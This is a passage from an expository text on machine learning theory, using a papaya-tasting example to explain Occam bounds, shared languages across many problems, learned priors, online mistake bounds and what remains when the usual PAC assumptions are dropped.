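The reason is that shorter programs can be padded in more ways. We can extend a 20-bit program to 1,000 bits by adding digits that don't affect its output, and almost 980 of those digits are free to vary. A 50-bit program leaves room for 30 fewer free digits, so it has about a billionth as many padded versions. The harder half of the proof shows that other kinds of programs cannot outnumber the padded ones by more than a constant factor. Leuenberger also requires that n not help in computing either prediction, because a number that large could itself contain a coded message.

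This explains why long programs favour simple predictions, but it relies on assumptions. Leuenberger lists five, including that the chosen programming language is simple and a principle of fairness, which here means one vote for each program. If each fitting rule had one vote instead, the vote on every untasted papaya would be a tie, as under the uniform average. Counting programs gives the copying rule a vast number of votes, one for each of its padded versions, and whether that is fair is the question at issue.

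Leuenberger thinks the constant in the theorem may be hundreds of bits, since similar constants are. The thousand hypotheses with the shortest programs may differ in length by only a few tens of bits, so the theorem doesn't settle their order, and neither does the simpler counting argument.

Leuenberger tries to remove the constant by assuming that the unknown deviations are equally likely to favour either prediction, so that they cancel in the expected number of votes. The paper itself raises the objection that if each deviation is 100 bits up or 100 bits down with equal chances, a 30-bit advantage for a is overturned in a quarter of cases, and b wins by a factor of 2^170. The paper replies that b need not be probable even then, since there may be other predictions besides a and b. But there are only two predictions when the question is whether the next papaya is tasty, so b has a chance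 of about one in four rather than one in a billion.

Leuenberger recommends measuring program length in the untyped lambda calculus, a programming language whose only kind of step is replacing one piece of text with another. One objection is that we cannot call a language simple before we have a measure of simplicity, to which Leuenberger replies that common sense is enough. Another is that insisting on a simple language already uses the razor. Leuenberger replies that the reason for insisting is reliability, since a complicated language can contain ready-made parts that make a complicated theory look short. This is a good reason to reject the computer with the contrary rule built in, and the newcomer can act on it before tasting anything. But it is not evidence that the papaya rules, or the rules in any other collection of problems, have short programs in the lambda calculus.

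## Learning which rules to call simple from many problems

A learner with many problems can wait until it has all the samples and then choose the language in which the fitting rules are shortest, instead of guessing a language in advance. The Occam bound normally doesn't hold if the learner chooses the language after seeing the data. It still holds here if the learner adds the length of the language's description to the length of the rules, and it counts that description only once for all the problems.

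### Paying for the language once

Suppose there are N problems, each with its own source, and the learner draws m examples from each source, independently of the others. A language L is a prefix-free code for rules. Before seeing any samples, the learner also fixes a prefix-free code for languages, in which L has a codeword of c bits. An account of the data consists of the codeword for L followed by the codewords, in L, of one rule for each problem. No account is the beginning of another, so Kraft's inequality applies to accounts as it does to single rules.

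Take one account, chosen before the samples arrive. If its rule for problem i has a true error of ε_i, that rule fits its m examples with a chance of at most e^(−ε_i m). The samples are independent, so the chance that all N rules fit is at most the product of these chances. That product is e^(−Nmε̄), where ε̄ is the average true error of the N rules. Now give each account the share δ × 2^(−length) of the permitted chance of being misled, as in the 1987 proof, and solve for ε̄. With probability at least 1 − δ, every account that fits all the samples satisfies

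ε̄ ≤ ((c + |h₁| + … + |h_N|) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (Nm).

Suppose the language takes 1,000 bits to describe, each rule takes 8 bits in it, each sample has 64 papayas, and δ is 0.05. With one problem the limit is about 11, which is useless. With 10 problems it is 1.17, with 100 it is 0.20, and with 1,000 it is 0.10. The language accounts for only 0.01 of the last figure. Adding more problems cannot bring the limit below 0.087, because each problem still needs 8 bits for its rule and has only 64 examples.

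A thousand bits are enough to describe a fairly rich language. The newcomer can use 896 of them to define seven new words, each a complete table of labels for the 128 possible papayas, and the remaining 104 to explain how to combine the words. Eight bits are then enough to name any of the 226 rules that depend on at most two of the seven words. If the newcomer instead wrote out every rule as a table of 128 labels, the limit would stay near 1.4 no matter how many problems there were.

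Not every problem has to suit the language. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 problems follow no rule that can be written briefly in L. The newcomer spends one extra bit per problem to mark the exceptions and writes out the rules for those 100 problems in full. The whole account then takes 22,000 bits instead of 9,000, and the limit rises from 0.10 to 0.24.

A short rule may well fit one sample by chance, but it is practically impossible for one short language to work for 1,000 samples by chance. If coin tosses decided all the labels, the 1,000 samples would contain about 50,000 random labels. There are at most 2^9,000 accounts of 9,000 bits or less, so the chance that any of them fits is below one in 2^40,000.

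The limit applies only to the average. The average can be 0.10 even if 195 of the 1,000 rules are no better than a coin toss, and the newcomer cannot tell from the formula which ones they are.

Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025), in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, proved a version for rules that do not fit perfectly. The average true error is then at most the average training error plus

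√(((c + total length of the rules) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2Nm)),

which is 0.22 in the example with 1,000 problems. They also give a tighter formula for cases where the training error is low. Neither result assumes anything about how the problems arose.

They applied the theorem to neural networks. Each network's thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, start from a random point and can move only along a few directions that all the tasks share. These directions serve as the language, and each task adds only a handful of numbers. On 60 tasks using tables of data, each task needed five numbers, and encoding these took 18.7 bits per task when done jointly and 43.2 when done separately. On 30 tasks made by shuffling the pixels of handwritten digits, the limit on the error rate was 0.196 for tasks learned together and 0.612 for tasks learned separately. The joint limit was lower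 in all eight combinations of data and network they tried, though in the hardest one it fell only from 0.994 to 0.830.

The number of bits a shared language saves also measures how closely the problems are related. Juba (2006) showed in *Estimating Relatedness via Data Compression* that one can learn rules for several problems separately, compress them together, and use the result to guarantee that the problems are related enough to benefit from joint learning.

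### From the problems seen to the next one

The shared-code limit applies only to new papayas from the thousand sources the newcomer has already sampled. A thousand-and-first source could be nothing like them. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) supplied the standard assumption that connects old problems to new ones. It assumes that problems come from a task environment, which is an unknown probability distribution over learning problems. The learner gets n problems drawn independently from this distribution and m independent examples from each problem.

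Under this assumption, the newcomer can run the 1987 argument again with whole problems in the place of papayas. Say that a language handles a problem if one of its rules of 8 bits or less fits the 64 examples. Let p be the chance that the language fails to handle a problem freshly drawn from the environment. A language chosen in advance handles all N problems with a chance of at most e^(−pN). Dividing δ among the languages by length, as before, gives

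p ≤ (c ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N.

The divisor is now N instead of Nm, because each problem counts as only one example of what the environment contains. With a 1,000-bit language, the limit on p is 0.70 after 1,000 problems and 0.07 after 10,000. So the newcomer can trust the language on the old problems long before trusting it on a new one.

This also fixes the weakness seen with the 51 fixed rules, where most fits were flukes if few problems were genuine. After 10,000 problems, the newcomer knows that a short rule will fit in at least 93% of new ones. For any new problem, the chance that some fitting 8-bit rule has a true error above 0.13 is at most 5%. Together, these bounds imply that at least 94% of the fits are good. The newcomer can now estimate the base rate, which the 1987 theorem gives no information about.

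Baxter's own theorem covers noisy labels and classes with infinitely many rules. The learner starts with a family of hypothesis classes and uses m examples from each of n problems to look for a class that contains a good rule for most problems in the environment. If n and m are large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every class in the family, the expected true error of the class's best rule on a new problem is at most ε above the average of the lowest training errors the class achieves on the n samples. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 130,000 problems with 6,400 examples each, even for the smallest possible family.

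The theorem is more useful for showing how these numbers grow. Baxter considers a neural network whose early layers compute k features of the input, using W weights that all n tasks share, and whose last layer combines the features separately for each task. The number of examples needed per task grows in proportion to k + W/n. With 10 features and 10,000 shared weights, and ignoring constant factors, one task alone needs 10,010 examples, 100 tasks need 110 each, and 1,000 tasks need 20 each. Once the learner has the features, a new task needs only 10 examples, provided that the number of earlier tasks was at least proportional to W. Baxter's earlier paper *Learning Internal Representations* (1995) argues that in fields such as speech and character recognition the shared part is much larger than the task-specific part, so the saving there could be drastic. In one experiment Baxter reports,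 a learner acquired a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

Here too, a class with a low average error can do badly on some problems. If its expected error on new problems is 0.05, up to one new problem in ten may have no rule in the class that beats a coin toss.

Someone still has to choose the family of classes, and Baxter calls this choice the learner's "hyper-bias". If the family contains only the class of all possible rules, the learner cannot narrow its search, and no class will suit the environment if all of them are badly skewed. Baxter argues that choosing a family is often much easier than choosing a class. For example, someone who doesn't know which features of an image matter may still be confident that a small set of useful features exists, and can let the learner find them.

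### Learned priors

Much of the later theory uses a prior over rules instead of a language. A PAC-Bayes bound is a PAC guarantee for a learner that outputs a probability distribution Q over rules, called the posterior, and draws a rule from Q for each prediction. Before seeing the sample, the learner fixes another distribution, the prior P. The bound's complexity term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over rules h drawn from Q. If Q puts all its probability on one rule h and P(h) is 2^(−|h|), this term is |h| ln 2, as in the Occam bound. If Q is spread evenly over four rules of 8 bits each, the term is only 6 ln 2, the same as for a single 6-bit rule, because the learner has not had to choose among the four.

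A learner must fix its prior before seeing the sample, so it cannot tune the prior on the current problem, but it can tune it on earlier ones. Pentina and Lampert (2014), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, learn the prior itself. The learner starts with a hyperprior, a distribution over possible priors, and uses n observed tasks from Baxter's environment to turn it into a hyperposterior. Their theorem bounds the expected error on a new task by the average training error on the observed tasks plus two terms. The first is the divergence between the hyperposterior and the hyperprior, which corresponds to the complexity of the language used to describe rules. The second is the average divergence between each task's posterior and the prior, which corresponds to the complexity of the rules in that language.

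The bound on the error approaches the observed error only if both the number of tasks and the number of examples per task grow. With many tasks but few examples in each, the penalty for choosing the language shrinks, but uncertainty within each task remains. If the learner instead has unlimited data from only a few tasks, it knows those tasks perfectly but still does not know the environment they come from.

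Every quantity in the bound is observable, so a learner can choose the hyperposterior that makes the bound smallest. Pentina and Lampert obtained two algorithms in this way. One assumes that the solutions to all tasks are small variations on a common prototype, and the other that they share a small set of features. Both did about as well as existing methods. As a numerical guarantee, the theorem is weak. For a hyperposterior that settles on one 1,000-bit language, the price of the language after 1,000 tasks is about 22, so the limit is useless. (Setting one constant in the proof to suit languages of that length lowers it to about 0.6.)

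Many others have refined the approach, including Ron Amit and Ron Meir in a 2018 paper on adjusting priors across tasks. According to Zakerinia and colleagues, the bounds in this line of work are either impossible to calculate for deep neural networks or too large by several orders of magnitude.

The method in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) comes closest to learning which rules to call simple. It uses data from several domains to choose a representation, meaning a way of re-describing the inputs. Most methods choose the representation that gives the lowest error on the observed domains. This one estimates, for each domain, how complex a rule has to be to work well on top of the representation, and chooses the representation for which the highest of these complexities is lowest.

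This helps because lower complexity makes later learning faster. Suppose the best rule of complexity J has an error of about 1/J under one representation and 1/J² under another. The learner's error on n new examples then falls roughly as n^(−1/2) with the first representation and n^(−2/3) with the second. With 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, the errors are about 0.03 and 0.01. Fukuchi and colleagues prove that as the amount of earlier data grows, the exponent approaches the best one any available representation can give.

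The guaranteed gap shrinks slowly. Even in the most favourable case, halving it requires squaring the number of earlier examples. The theorem also assumes that the observed domains are independent draws that cover the whole range of domains fairly evenly, and it puts technical conditions on the set of representations. According to the paper, constructing a concrete set that meets those conditions is an open problem. In experiments, adding a penalty for complex rules helped several existing methods learn new tasks from fewer examples.

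Learned priors usually keep some bias chosen by hand. *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a method for learning a prior over systems that change over time, so that a few observations are enough to identify a new one. The training objective follows a PAC-Bayes bound but adds terms that are not in the theorem, including one that steers the prior towards stable systems.

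### When the problems are few, linked or changing

The shared-code limit for problems already seen doesn't assume a task environment, so it holds for any collection of problems. With few problems, though, the learner must use a smaller language to keep the limit low. With 10 problems, 64 examples each and 8-bit rules, the newcomer can keep the limit below 0.25 only with a language of at most 146 bits, which is enough for one new word and a few instructions.

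The limit on the failure rate p for new problems assumes that the problems are independent draws from one environment. A weaker limit holds without this assumption. Even if an opponent picks each source after seeing how the learner did on the last, the same formula limits the chance that the language fails on the next problem given everything before it, averaged over the N problems. But this average may be a poor guide to future problems. Suppose the 10,000 problems come in batches of ten near-copies. A language that handles the first problem in a batch will almost certainly handle the other nine, so the average failure rate is low. But the newcomer has seen only 1,000 separate draws, so the limit for a fresh batch is 0.70 instead of 0.07.

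If the environment changes gradually, the newcomer can rely on recent problems and ignore old ones. Suppose no language's failure rate can rise by more than one in 100,000 from one problem to the next. The last 10,000 problems then give an upper bound of about 0.12 on the failure rate for the next problem, including 0.05 to allow for the drift. If the rate could rise a hundred times as fast, no number of recent problems would give a bound below 1.

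Work on lifelong learning builds such updating into the algorithm. *PAC-Bayesian Lifelong Learning For Multi-Armed Bandits* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks that arrive one at a time. In each task, the learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The paper derives lower bounds on the average reward that a given prior would earn in a new task, and algorithms that maximise these bounds did better than a baseline without them. *Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory* (2024) lets the prior change as tasks arrive, at an adjustable speed.

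A learner can also get a guarantee without assuming anything about the next problem, though the guarantee may turn out to be empty. A language chosen from earlier problems is fixed before the next sample arrives, so the ordinary Occam bound applies to the next problem, wherever it comes from, with no added term for having learned the language. If the new problem is unlike the old ones, no short rule will fit the sample, and the learner will notice. Zakerinia and colleagues transfer their shared directions to new tasks in this way, and add a few random directions in case the shared ones are not enough. For the shuffled digits, the bound for a new task fell from 0.604 to 0.151. When the tasks differed by a permutation of the labels instead, it fell only from 0.581 to 0.497.

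In *Transfer Learning using Kolmogorov Complexity*, Mahmud and Ray weight each rule h by 2^(−K(h|t)), where K(h|t) is the Kolmogorov complexity of h given the rules t of the earlier tasks. By Solomonoff's error bound, if h is the true rule for the new task, the total expected squared error on that task is at most about 0.35 K(h|t). A program may ignore its input, so K(h|t) exceeds K(h) by at most a constant, and they conclude that using earlier tasks is "always justified". This holds only up to that constant, which matters in a problem as small as the newcomer's.

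They tested a computable substitute on decision trees, which classify a case by a series of questions, using eight public databases with little or no connection between them. In all 12 trials, a tree learner made fewer errors if it had first learned from another database. On a database about the bacterium *E. coli*, for example, the error rate fell from 20.6% to about 10%. But the yeast database, the closest in subject, helped least, and one about German credit applicants helped more. The learner therefore probably carried over something general, such as a good size or shape for a tree, rather than knowledge of the subject.

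### Theories, hypotheses and a machine that changes

A Bayesian learner can reach similar results with a hierarchical prior, which assigns probability to broad theories and then divides each theory's share among its specific hypotheses. The blog post *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* points out that this favors simplicity even if all the theories start out equally probable, because a theory with many hypotheses has to spread its share more thinly.

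The newcomer could give equal probability to two theories: "one question settles the matter", with its 14 rules, and "certain answers are required", with its 2,187. Each one-question rule then starts with about 156 times the probability of a typical rule of the other kind. If the right rule in a problem turns out to use one question, the odds in favour of the first theory grow by the same factor. After three such problems the odds are nearly four million to one, and the newcomer strongly expects that one question will settle the fourth. A learner can also identify the relevant theory quickly within a single problem. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves that when a learner faces several types of task, the probability it gives to the wrong types typically shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

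According to the post, it is unclear what counts as one theory. Ptolemy's astronomy and Copernicus's might be two theories, or two versions of the theory that planets move in circles, and the prior probabilities depend on which we choose. This choice may decide the outcome in a single problem, but over many problems, evidence like the factor of 156 soon outweighs any moderate difference in the starting shares.

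*Parsimonious Inference* (Duersch and Catanach, 2021) proposes a general rule for the top layer, which is to give less probability to priors with longer descriptions. This is the Bayesian counterpart of counting c bits for the language. The learner balances accurate predictions against the information needed to describe the prior and the information gained in moving from prior to posterior. The length of a description still depends on the program that interprets it. Duersch and Catanach show how to compare several interpreters by how hard each is to simulate on the others, but they acknowledge that which interpreters to compare remains a subjective choice.

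Solomonoff wrote in *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning* that one can use the universal prior for every problem, but he called the idea that this is useful a "half truth", because for most problems the errors will shrink very slowly. In his view, a good predictor needs a different prior for each field and should update it after every problem it solves.

Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* describes an ideal learner that, given 100 problems, would find one short program for the whole batch. This is the shared-code idea with a universal computer in place of the code for languages. Since that search could take very long, Solomonoff proposes an approximation. The learner solves the first problem using a universal computer M, then changes M into a new computer M′ whose predictions for the second problem are the same as those of M for the second problem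 given the first. M′ thus contains whatever the learner gained from the first problem. After the second problem M′ becomes M″, and so on through all 100. Solomonoff had once thought the dependence on the choice of computer a serious flaw, but here the learner uses that choice to store experience.

Finding M′ exactly takes far too long, but it is easy to approximate. One way is to count how often each symbol has appeared in earlier solutions and make its probability proportional to the count plus one. At the start, when all seven questions are equally likely, naming one takes 2.8 bits. If nine of the first ten rules used question 1, its probability rises to 10/17 and naming it takes 0.8 bits, so the copying rule becomes simpler.

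Shorter descriptions also speed up the search. Solomonoff uses a search method invented by Leonid Levin. It takes roughly the time needed to test the solution divided by the solution's probability, so shortening the description by one bit halves the search time. Schmidhuber's *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* describes a system of this kind that reuses successful programs from earlier tasks. It learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, for any number of disks. Özkural's *Gigamachine* (2017) presents a version designed for desktop computers that also looks for recurring fragments in its solutions and learns to reuse them.

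### Whether what is learned is simplicity

These arguments do not require the learned language to favour rules that people would call simple. As with the 14 random tables, the limits would be the same if the seven words in the newcomer's language were tables filled in by coin tosses and the problems happened to combine them. This leads to the objection that the method justifies whatever bias has worked, and that calling this bias "simplicity" adds nothing.

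Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, concludes that no notion of simplicity is privileged, because each depends on a choice of language. Learners start from beliefs that earlier learners passed on through evolution, upbringing, culture and science. Over time, their sense of what is simple comes to fit the world well and changes little, and they mistake it for a basic principle. On this view, people do well to prefer simple rules because experience with many earlier problems has shaped what they call simple. This is a plausible account of human intuition, but Muhlstein gives no test that would distinguish it from other accounts.

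The objection is right about simplicity in the everyday sense, but it wrongly suggests that the guarantee covers any bias with a record of success. Suppose the newcomer solves 1,000 problems with 1,000 unrelated rules, then defines a language that lists those rules and gives each a 10-bit name. This bias has worked every time, but the list takes 128,000 bits, and the resulting limit on the average error is 1.5, which is too high to guarantee anything. The guarantee is useful only when the language is short compared with the evidence for it, so brevity still matters in describing the language itself.

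How short a language is depends on the code for languages, which someone also had to choose. Changing that code can add a constant large enough to dominate the limit for a single problem, but the effect is small when spread over thousands of problems. If a different code made the newcomer's language 1,000 bits longer, the limit on the average error over 1,000 old problems would rise by only 0.01. The limit on the failure rate with new problems would rise by 0.07 after 10,000 of them.

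Goodman's puzzle about green and grue returns at this level. If the language that has served the newcomer for 10,000 problems is altered so that every word reverses its meaning from problem 10,001 onwards, the altered language needs perhaps a few dozen more bits and fits the old problems equally well, but it leads to the opposite rule in every new one. Baxter's assumption that every problem is drawn from the same environment excludes the altered language, because it means that a problem's place in the sequence doesn't affect which rules are likely to be right. A newcomer who uses the learned language on the next problem is relying on that assumption.

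## What is left when the PAC assumptions are dropped

Within each problem, the Occam bound also assumes that a rule fits the sample perfectly, that the examples are drawn independently, and that new cases come from the same source. Sterkenburg reports disagreement about how often these conditions hold. Grünwald thinks the i.i.d. assumption may be quite realistic in some situations, while the statistician Glenn Shafer is more sceptical. Dropping one of the assumptions usually still leaves a guarantee, but it is weaker or concerns something other than the next case.

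### No rule fits perfectly

Some labels may be wrong, or the right rule may be missing from the newcomer's list. The newcomer must then choose a rule that mislabels part of the sample. The proof needs one change. It no longer asks how likely a bad rule is to make no mistakes on m examples, but how likely a rule's training error is to fall short of its true error by t or more. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, puts this chance at no more than e^(−2mt²). Setting that equal to the rule's share of δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

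true error ≤ training error + √((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

With an 8-bit rule, 64 papayas and δ = 0.05, the margin above the training error is 0.26, while the limit for a perfect fit was 0.13. Halving the margin takes four times as many papayas, compared with twice as many for a perfect fit. To reach 0.01, the newcomer needs about 43,000 papayas, or 855 if the rule fits them all.

The difference arises because a rule is unlikely to get a perfect record by luck. A rule that is wrong about a tenth of all papayas classifies all 64 in a sample correctly only about once in 850 samples. But a rule no better than a coin toss has a training error of 39% or less about once in 20 samples.

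If the rule mislabels one papaya in 64, the simple formula raises the limit from 0.13 to 0.27, which overstates the effect of a single mistake. A sharper version of the inequality, which accounts for how low the training error is, gives 0.17.

### Examples that resemble one another

Suppose the 64 papayas come from eight trees, eight from each, and papayas from the same tree have the same answers and the same taste. A rule that gets one papaya from a tree right gets all eight right, so the newcomer has only eight independent tests of the rule. A rule that is wrong about a quarter of all papayas passes eight tests about one time in ten. With m = 8, the limit on the error rate of a perfectly fitting 8-bit rule is 1.07, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. To bring the limit back to 0.13, the newcomer must taste papayas from 64 trees.

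Examples rarely fall into such neat groups. More often, each example resembles its neighbours and the resemblance fades with distance, as it might for papayas in the order of picking. The usual remedy is to count only examples that are far enough apart to be nearly independent. Suppose the newcomer tastes 640 papayas and counts every tenth. Suppose also that one could replace each counted papaya with an independent one, with only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the two differ. Then the 64 counted papayas match an independent sample except with a chance of at most 0.0064. The limit is again 0.13, with 0.0064 added to δ. This method requires ten times as many papayas, and the newcomer has to know how fast the resemblance fades. If it never fades, perhaps because one season's rain determines how every papaya tastes, tasting more papayas from that season does not help.

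As with linked problems, the ordinary limit of 0.13 still holds for an average. Here it is the average of the chances that a rule fitting the data will mislabel each papaya, given all those before it. But over 64 papayas these chances may add up to 8.5, which is enough for the rule to be wrong about every new tree.

### New papayas from another farm

The newcomer may learn from a northern farm's papayas and then shop at a southern one. Let d be the most that any event's probability can differ between the two farms. Mislabeling a papaya is one such event, so the rule's error in the south is at most its error in the north plus d. If d is 0.1, the limit on its error rises from 0.13 to 0.23.

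Another bound is sometimes better than the distance bound. If no kind of papaya is more than B times as common in the south as in the north, the error in the south is at most B times the error in the north. Suppose all 128 kinds are equally common in the north, and the south grows only the 64 kinds for which the answer to question 1 is yes, all equally common. Then d is one half and the distance bound is 0.63, while B is 2 and the bound that uses it is 0.27.

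Neither bound helps if the south grows kinds of papaya that the north does not. Suppose a papaya is tasty exactly when its answers to questions 1 and 7 differ. In the north the answer to question 7 is always no, so the rule "copy the answer to question 1" is perfect there. In the south it is always yes, so the same rule is wrong about every papaya. A larger sample from the north would not reveal the problem. The right rule also fits the northern papayas, but a learner using Occam's razor would reject it because it needs two questions instead of one. Any other way of choosing between the two rules would also be a guess, because the answer to question 7 never varies in the north.

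A learner with a short list of rules can measure the distance between farms in a way that ignores irrelevant differences. Let D be the largest gap, over all pairs of rules on the list, between how often the pair disagrees in the north and how often it disagrees in the south. The newcomer can estimate D by looking at papayas without tasting them. Now take any rule h, and any other rule g on the list. Wherever h is wrong, either g is wrong too or the two disagree. It follows that

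southern error of h ≤ northern error of h + D + (northern error of g + southern error of g).

A shorter list has fewer pairs of rules, so D can't be higher. But the newcomer can't measure the bracketed term without tasting southern papayas, and that term can be large even when D is 0. If the 64 kinds on each farm are equally common, every pair of one-question rules disagrees equally often on both farms, so D is 0. Yet for each of the 14 rules, the northern and southern errors add up to 1. If the newcomer adds the right rule to the list, the bracketed term drops to 0 for that rule, but D rises to 1, so the bound is useless with or without it.

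Gradual change is easier to handle. Suppose the draws are independent but the source shifts by a distance of up to 0.001 from one papaya to the next. An 8-bit rule that fits the last m papayas then has an error on the next one of at most 8.5/m + 0.0005(m + 1), where the first term allows for luck and the second for drift. This bound is lowest, at 0.13, when m is about 130. Including older papayas raises it, so more experience cannot bring it below 0.13.

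### At most |h| mistakes, in any order

One can also drop the assumption that the data are random. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992), a learner sees inputs one at a time, predicts each label and then learns the right one. There is no underlying distribution or random sample, and an opponent may choose the inputs and their order.

The newcomer gives each rule h the weight 2^(−|h|). For each papaya, the newcomer adds up the weights of the rules that label it tasty and the weights of those that don't, and predicts the label with the larger total. After tasting the papaya, the newcomer deletes every rule that was wrong about it.

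The total weight starts at 1 or less by Kraft's inequality. Each mistake means the heavier side was wrong, so it removes at least half of the remaining weight. After M mistakes, at most 2^(−M) is left. If some rule h is perfect, the newcomer never deletes it, so at least its weight of 2^(−|h|) is left. Therefore 2^(−|h|) ≤ 2^(−M), so M ≤ |h|.

If the perfect rule has an 8-bit codeword, the newcomer makes at most 8 mistakes over any number of papayas. Solomonoff's predictor has a similar bound, but no computer can run it, whereas a newcomer with a short list of rules can do the calculations by hand. If the perfect rule for both farms has a 12-bit codeword, the newcomer makes at most 12 mistakes across the two. However, all 12 may come just after the move south, and the bound requires the newcomer to taste each papaya after guessing.

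If the papayas are i.i.d., the newcomer again has a guarantee about new cases. The chance of a mistake on each papaya is the true error of the predictor the newcomer is using then. Over 64 papayas, the expected true errors add up to at most eight. If the newcomer stops at a random point and keeps the current predictor, its expected true error is therefore at most 8/64, or 0.125, which is close to the Occam limit.

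Littlestone and Warmuth also prove a converse for lists of rules in which every combination of predictions occurs on some input. The seven rules of the form "copy the answer to question i" qualify, because the 128 papayas include every combination of answers. For any deterministic learner, let M_i be the largest number of mistakes it can make when rule i is the right one. Then the sum of 2^(−M_i) over the rules is less than 2.

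This is Kraft's inequality with a limit of 2 instead of 1. A learner can make at most two mistakes whichever question is the right one, since 7/4 is less than 2. Alternatively, it can make no mistakes if question 1 is the right one, but it must then allow three mistakes for each of the other six if it treats them alike. Any learner that favours some rules must allow more mistakes on others, whether or not the rules it favours are simple.

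### What an opponent can do with infinitely many rules

When the list of hypotheses is infinite, a class that is easy to learn from random examples can become impossible to learn if the examples aren't random. Suppose a papaya is tasty when it weighs more than some exact cut-off. With 95% probability, any cut-off that fits 64 random papayas has a true error of at most 0.06. But an opponent can always offer a papaya that is heavier than every known bad one and lighter than every known good one. Whatever the learner predicts, the opposite answer is still possible. The weights converge on a single cut-off, and a learner who sees the papayas in this order is wrong every time.

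Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, shows that a learner can have a mistake bound that depends only on the right rule if and only if the class of rules can be split into a numbered list of subclasses, each with finite Littlestone dimension. A subclass's Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force in it. The learner in the proof runs one predictor for each subclass and follows the one with the lowest sum of its position on the list and its mistakes so far. If the right rule is in subclass k, with dimension d, the learner makes at most (d + k)² mistakes. For the third subclass, with d = 4, the bound is 49.

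Much like structural risk minimisation, this learner trades fit against position on a list, and it works with any numbering of the subclasses. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (Lu, 2026) settles when a weaker requirement can be met, in which the learner must eventually stop making mistakes but their number may also depend on the order of the inputs. The proof, which Lu developed with OpenAI's GPT models and which a computer has checked, puts all finite records of examples into one fixed order. The learner bases its predictions on whichever part of its experience comes earliest in that order. Each mistake moves it to an earlier record, and for any one correct rule this can happen only finitely many times. So wherever any learner succeeds, a learner with a fixed order does too. But the order ranks pieces of evidence rather than rules, and Lu does not present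 it as a measure of complexity.

### When no rule is perfect

If no rule on the list is perfect, a learner that deletes every rule that errs ends up with none. Littlestone and Warmuth therefore reduce the weight of such a rule instead. Suppose the newcomer, after each mistake of their own, halves the weight of every rule that was wrong. The heavier side was wrong, so at least half of the total weight falls by half, and the total drops to three quarters or less. A rule that makes k mistakes keeps a weight of at least 2^(−(|h| + k)). This gives

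M ≤ (|h| + k) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 (|h| + k).

If an 8-bit rule makes ten mistakes, the newcomer makes at most 43. In general, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than twice as many mistakes as the best rule. An opponent can make the learner wrong every time by always giving the label it did not predict, while one of the two rules "every papaya is tasty" and "no papaya is tasty" is wrong at most half the time.

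A learner that randomises its predictions does better, provided that the opponent has to fix each label before seeing the prediction. According to *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023), the best possible expected number of mistakes is half the best deterministic bound, up to negligible terms. With a gentler penalty, tuned to the number of predictions T and to the length |h|, the expected number of mistakes is at most

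k + √(T |h| ln 2 / 2).

The excess over k is the learner's regret. For an 8-bit rule, it is at most 53 over 1,000 predictions and 167 over 10,000. The regret per prediction is at most √(|h| ln 2 / (2T)), which is the margin for imperfect fit without the term for δ. The penalty for a rule's length is therefore the same whether or not the data are drawn at random.

Littlestone and Warmuth also cover the case where the right rule changes. They stop reducing a rule's weight once it falls below a small fraction of the total, so a rule that has done badly can recover quickly. With 14 equally weighted rules and suitable settings, the newcomer makes at most 15 mistakes in each stretch during which one of the rules is perfect. The newcomer doesn't need to know when the stretches begin.

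Grünwald's talk *Lucky Ockham* compares prediction with no probabilistic assumptions about the data, bounds relative to the best available rule for i.i.d. examples, and bounds that a learner can calculate from its own sample. In all three settings, the penalty for a rule h depends on −log W(h), where W(h) is the weight the learner gave h in advance. If W(h) = 2^(−|h|), then −log₂ W(h) is the rule's description length |h|.

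Grünwald calls a learner lucky if the best rule turns out to have a high weight, and points out that betting on luck does little harm if the bet fails. Suppose the newcomer gives half the weight to the 14 one-question rules and spreads the other half over all 2^128 rules. If a one-question rule is right, the newcomer makes at most four mistakes. If not, the limit is 129 instead of 128. Grünwald argues from such calculations that simplicity is not arbitrary, since no choice of weights makes the set of all parabolas simpler than the set of all straight lines. He grants that the choice of which small subset to favour is still subjective.

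### Why low regret may be worth nothing

Regret compares the learner with the best rule on the list, so low regret is valuable only if that rule is good. Suppose coin tosses decide 1,000 labels. The best of the 14 one-question rules will be wrong about 470 times, by luck, and the learner about 500 times. The regret is about 30, within its limit of 36, even though the learner did no better than guessing.

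The bound limits only the total number of mistakes, even if one rule has done well so far. Without a random source of examples, the next prediction has no defined probability of being wrong, and an opponent can at any moment start choosing examples that the best rule gets wrong.

The table lists the guarantees, and its third column applies them to an 8-bit rule, 64 papayas and δ = 0.05. R stands for |h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ), which is about 8.5 in this example.

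| Assumptions kept | Guarantee | In the example | What the learner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect fit, independent examples, same source | True error ≤ R/m | 0.13 | Nothing |
| Independent examples, same source | True error ≤ training error + √(R/2m) | Training error + 0.26 | Fast improvement with more examples |
| Perfect fit, same source, b independent groups | True error ≤ R/b | 1.07 for 8 groups | Most of the sample |
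| Perfect fit, independent examples, new source at distance d | New error ≤ R/m + d | 0.13 + d | A limit it can calculate from the sample |
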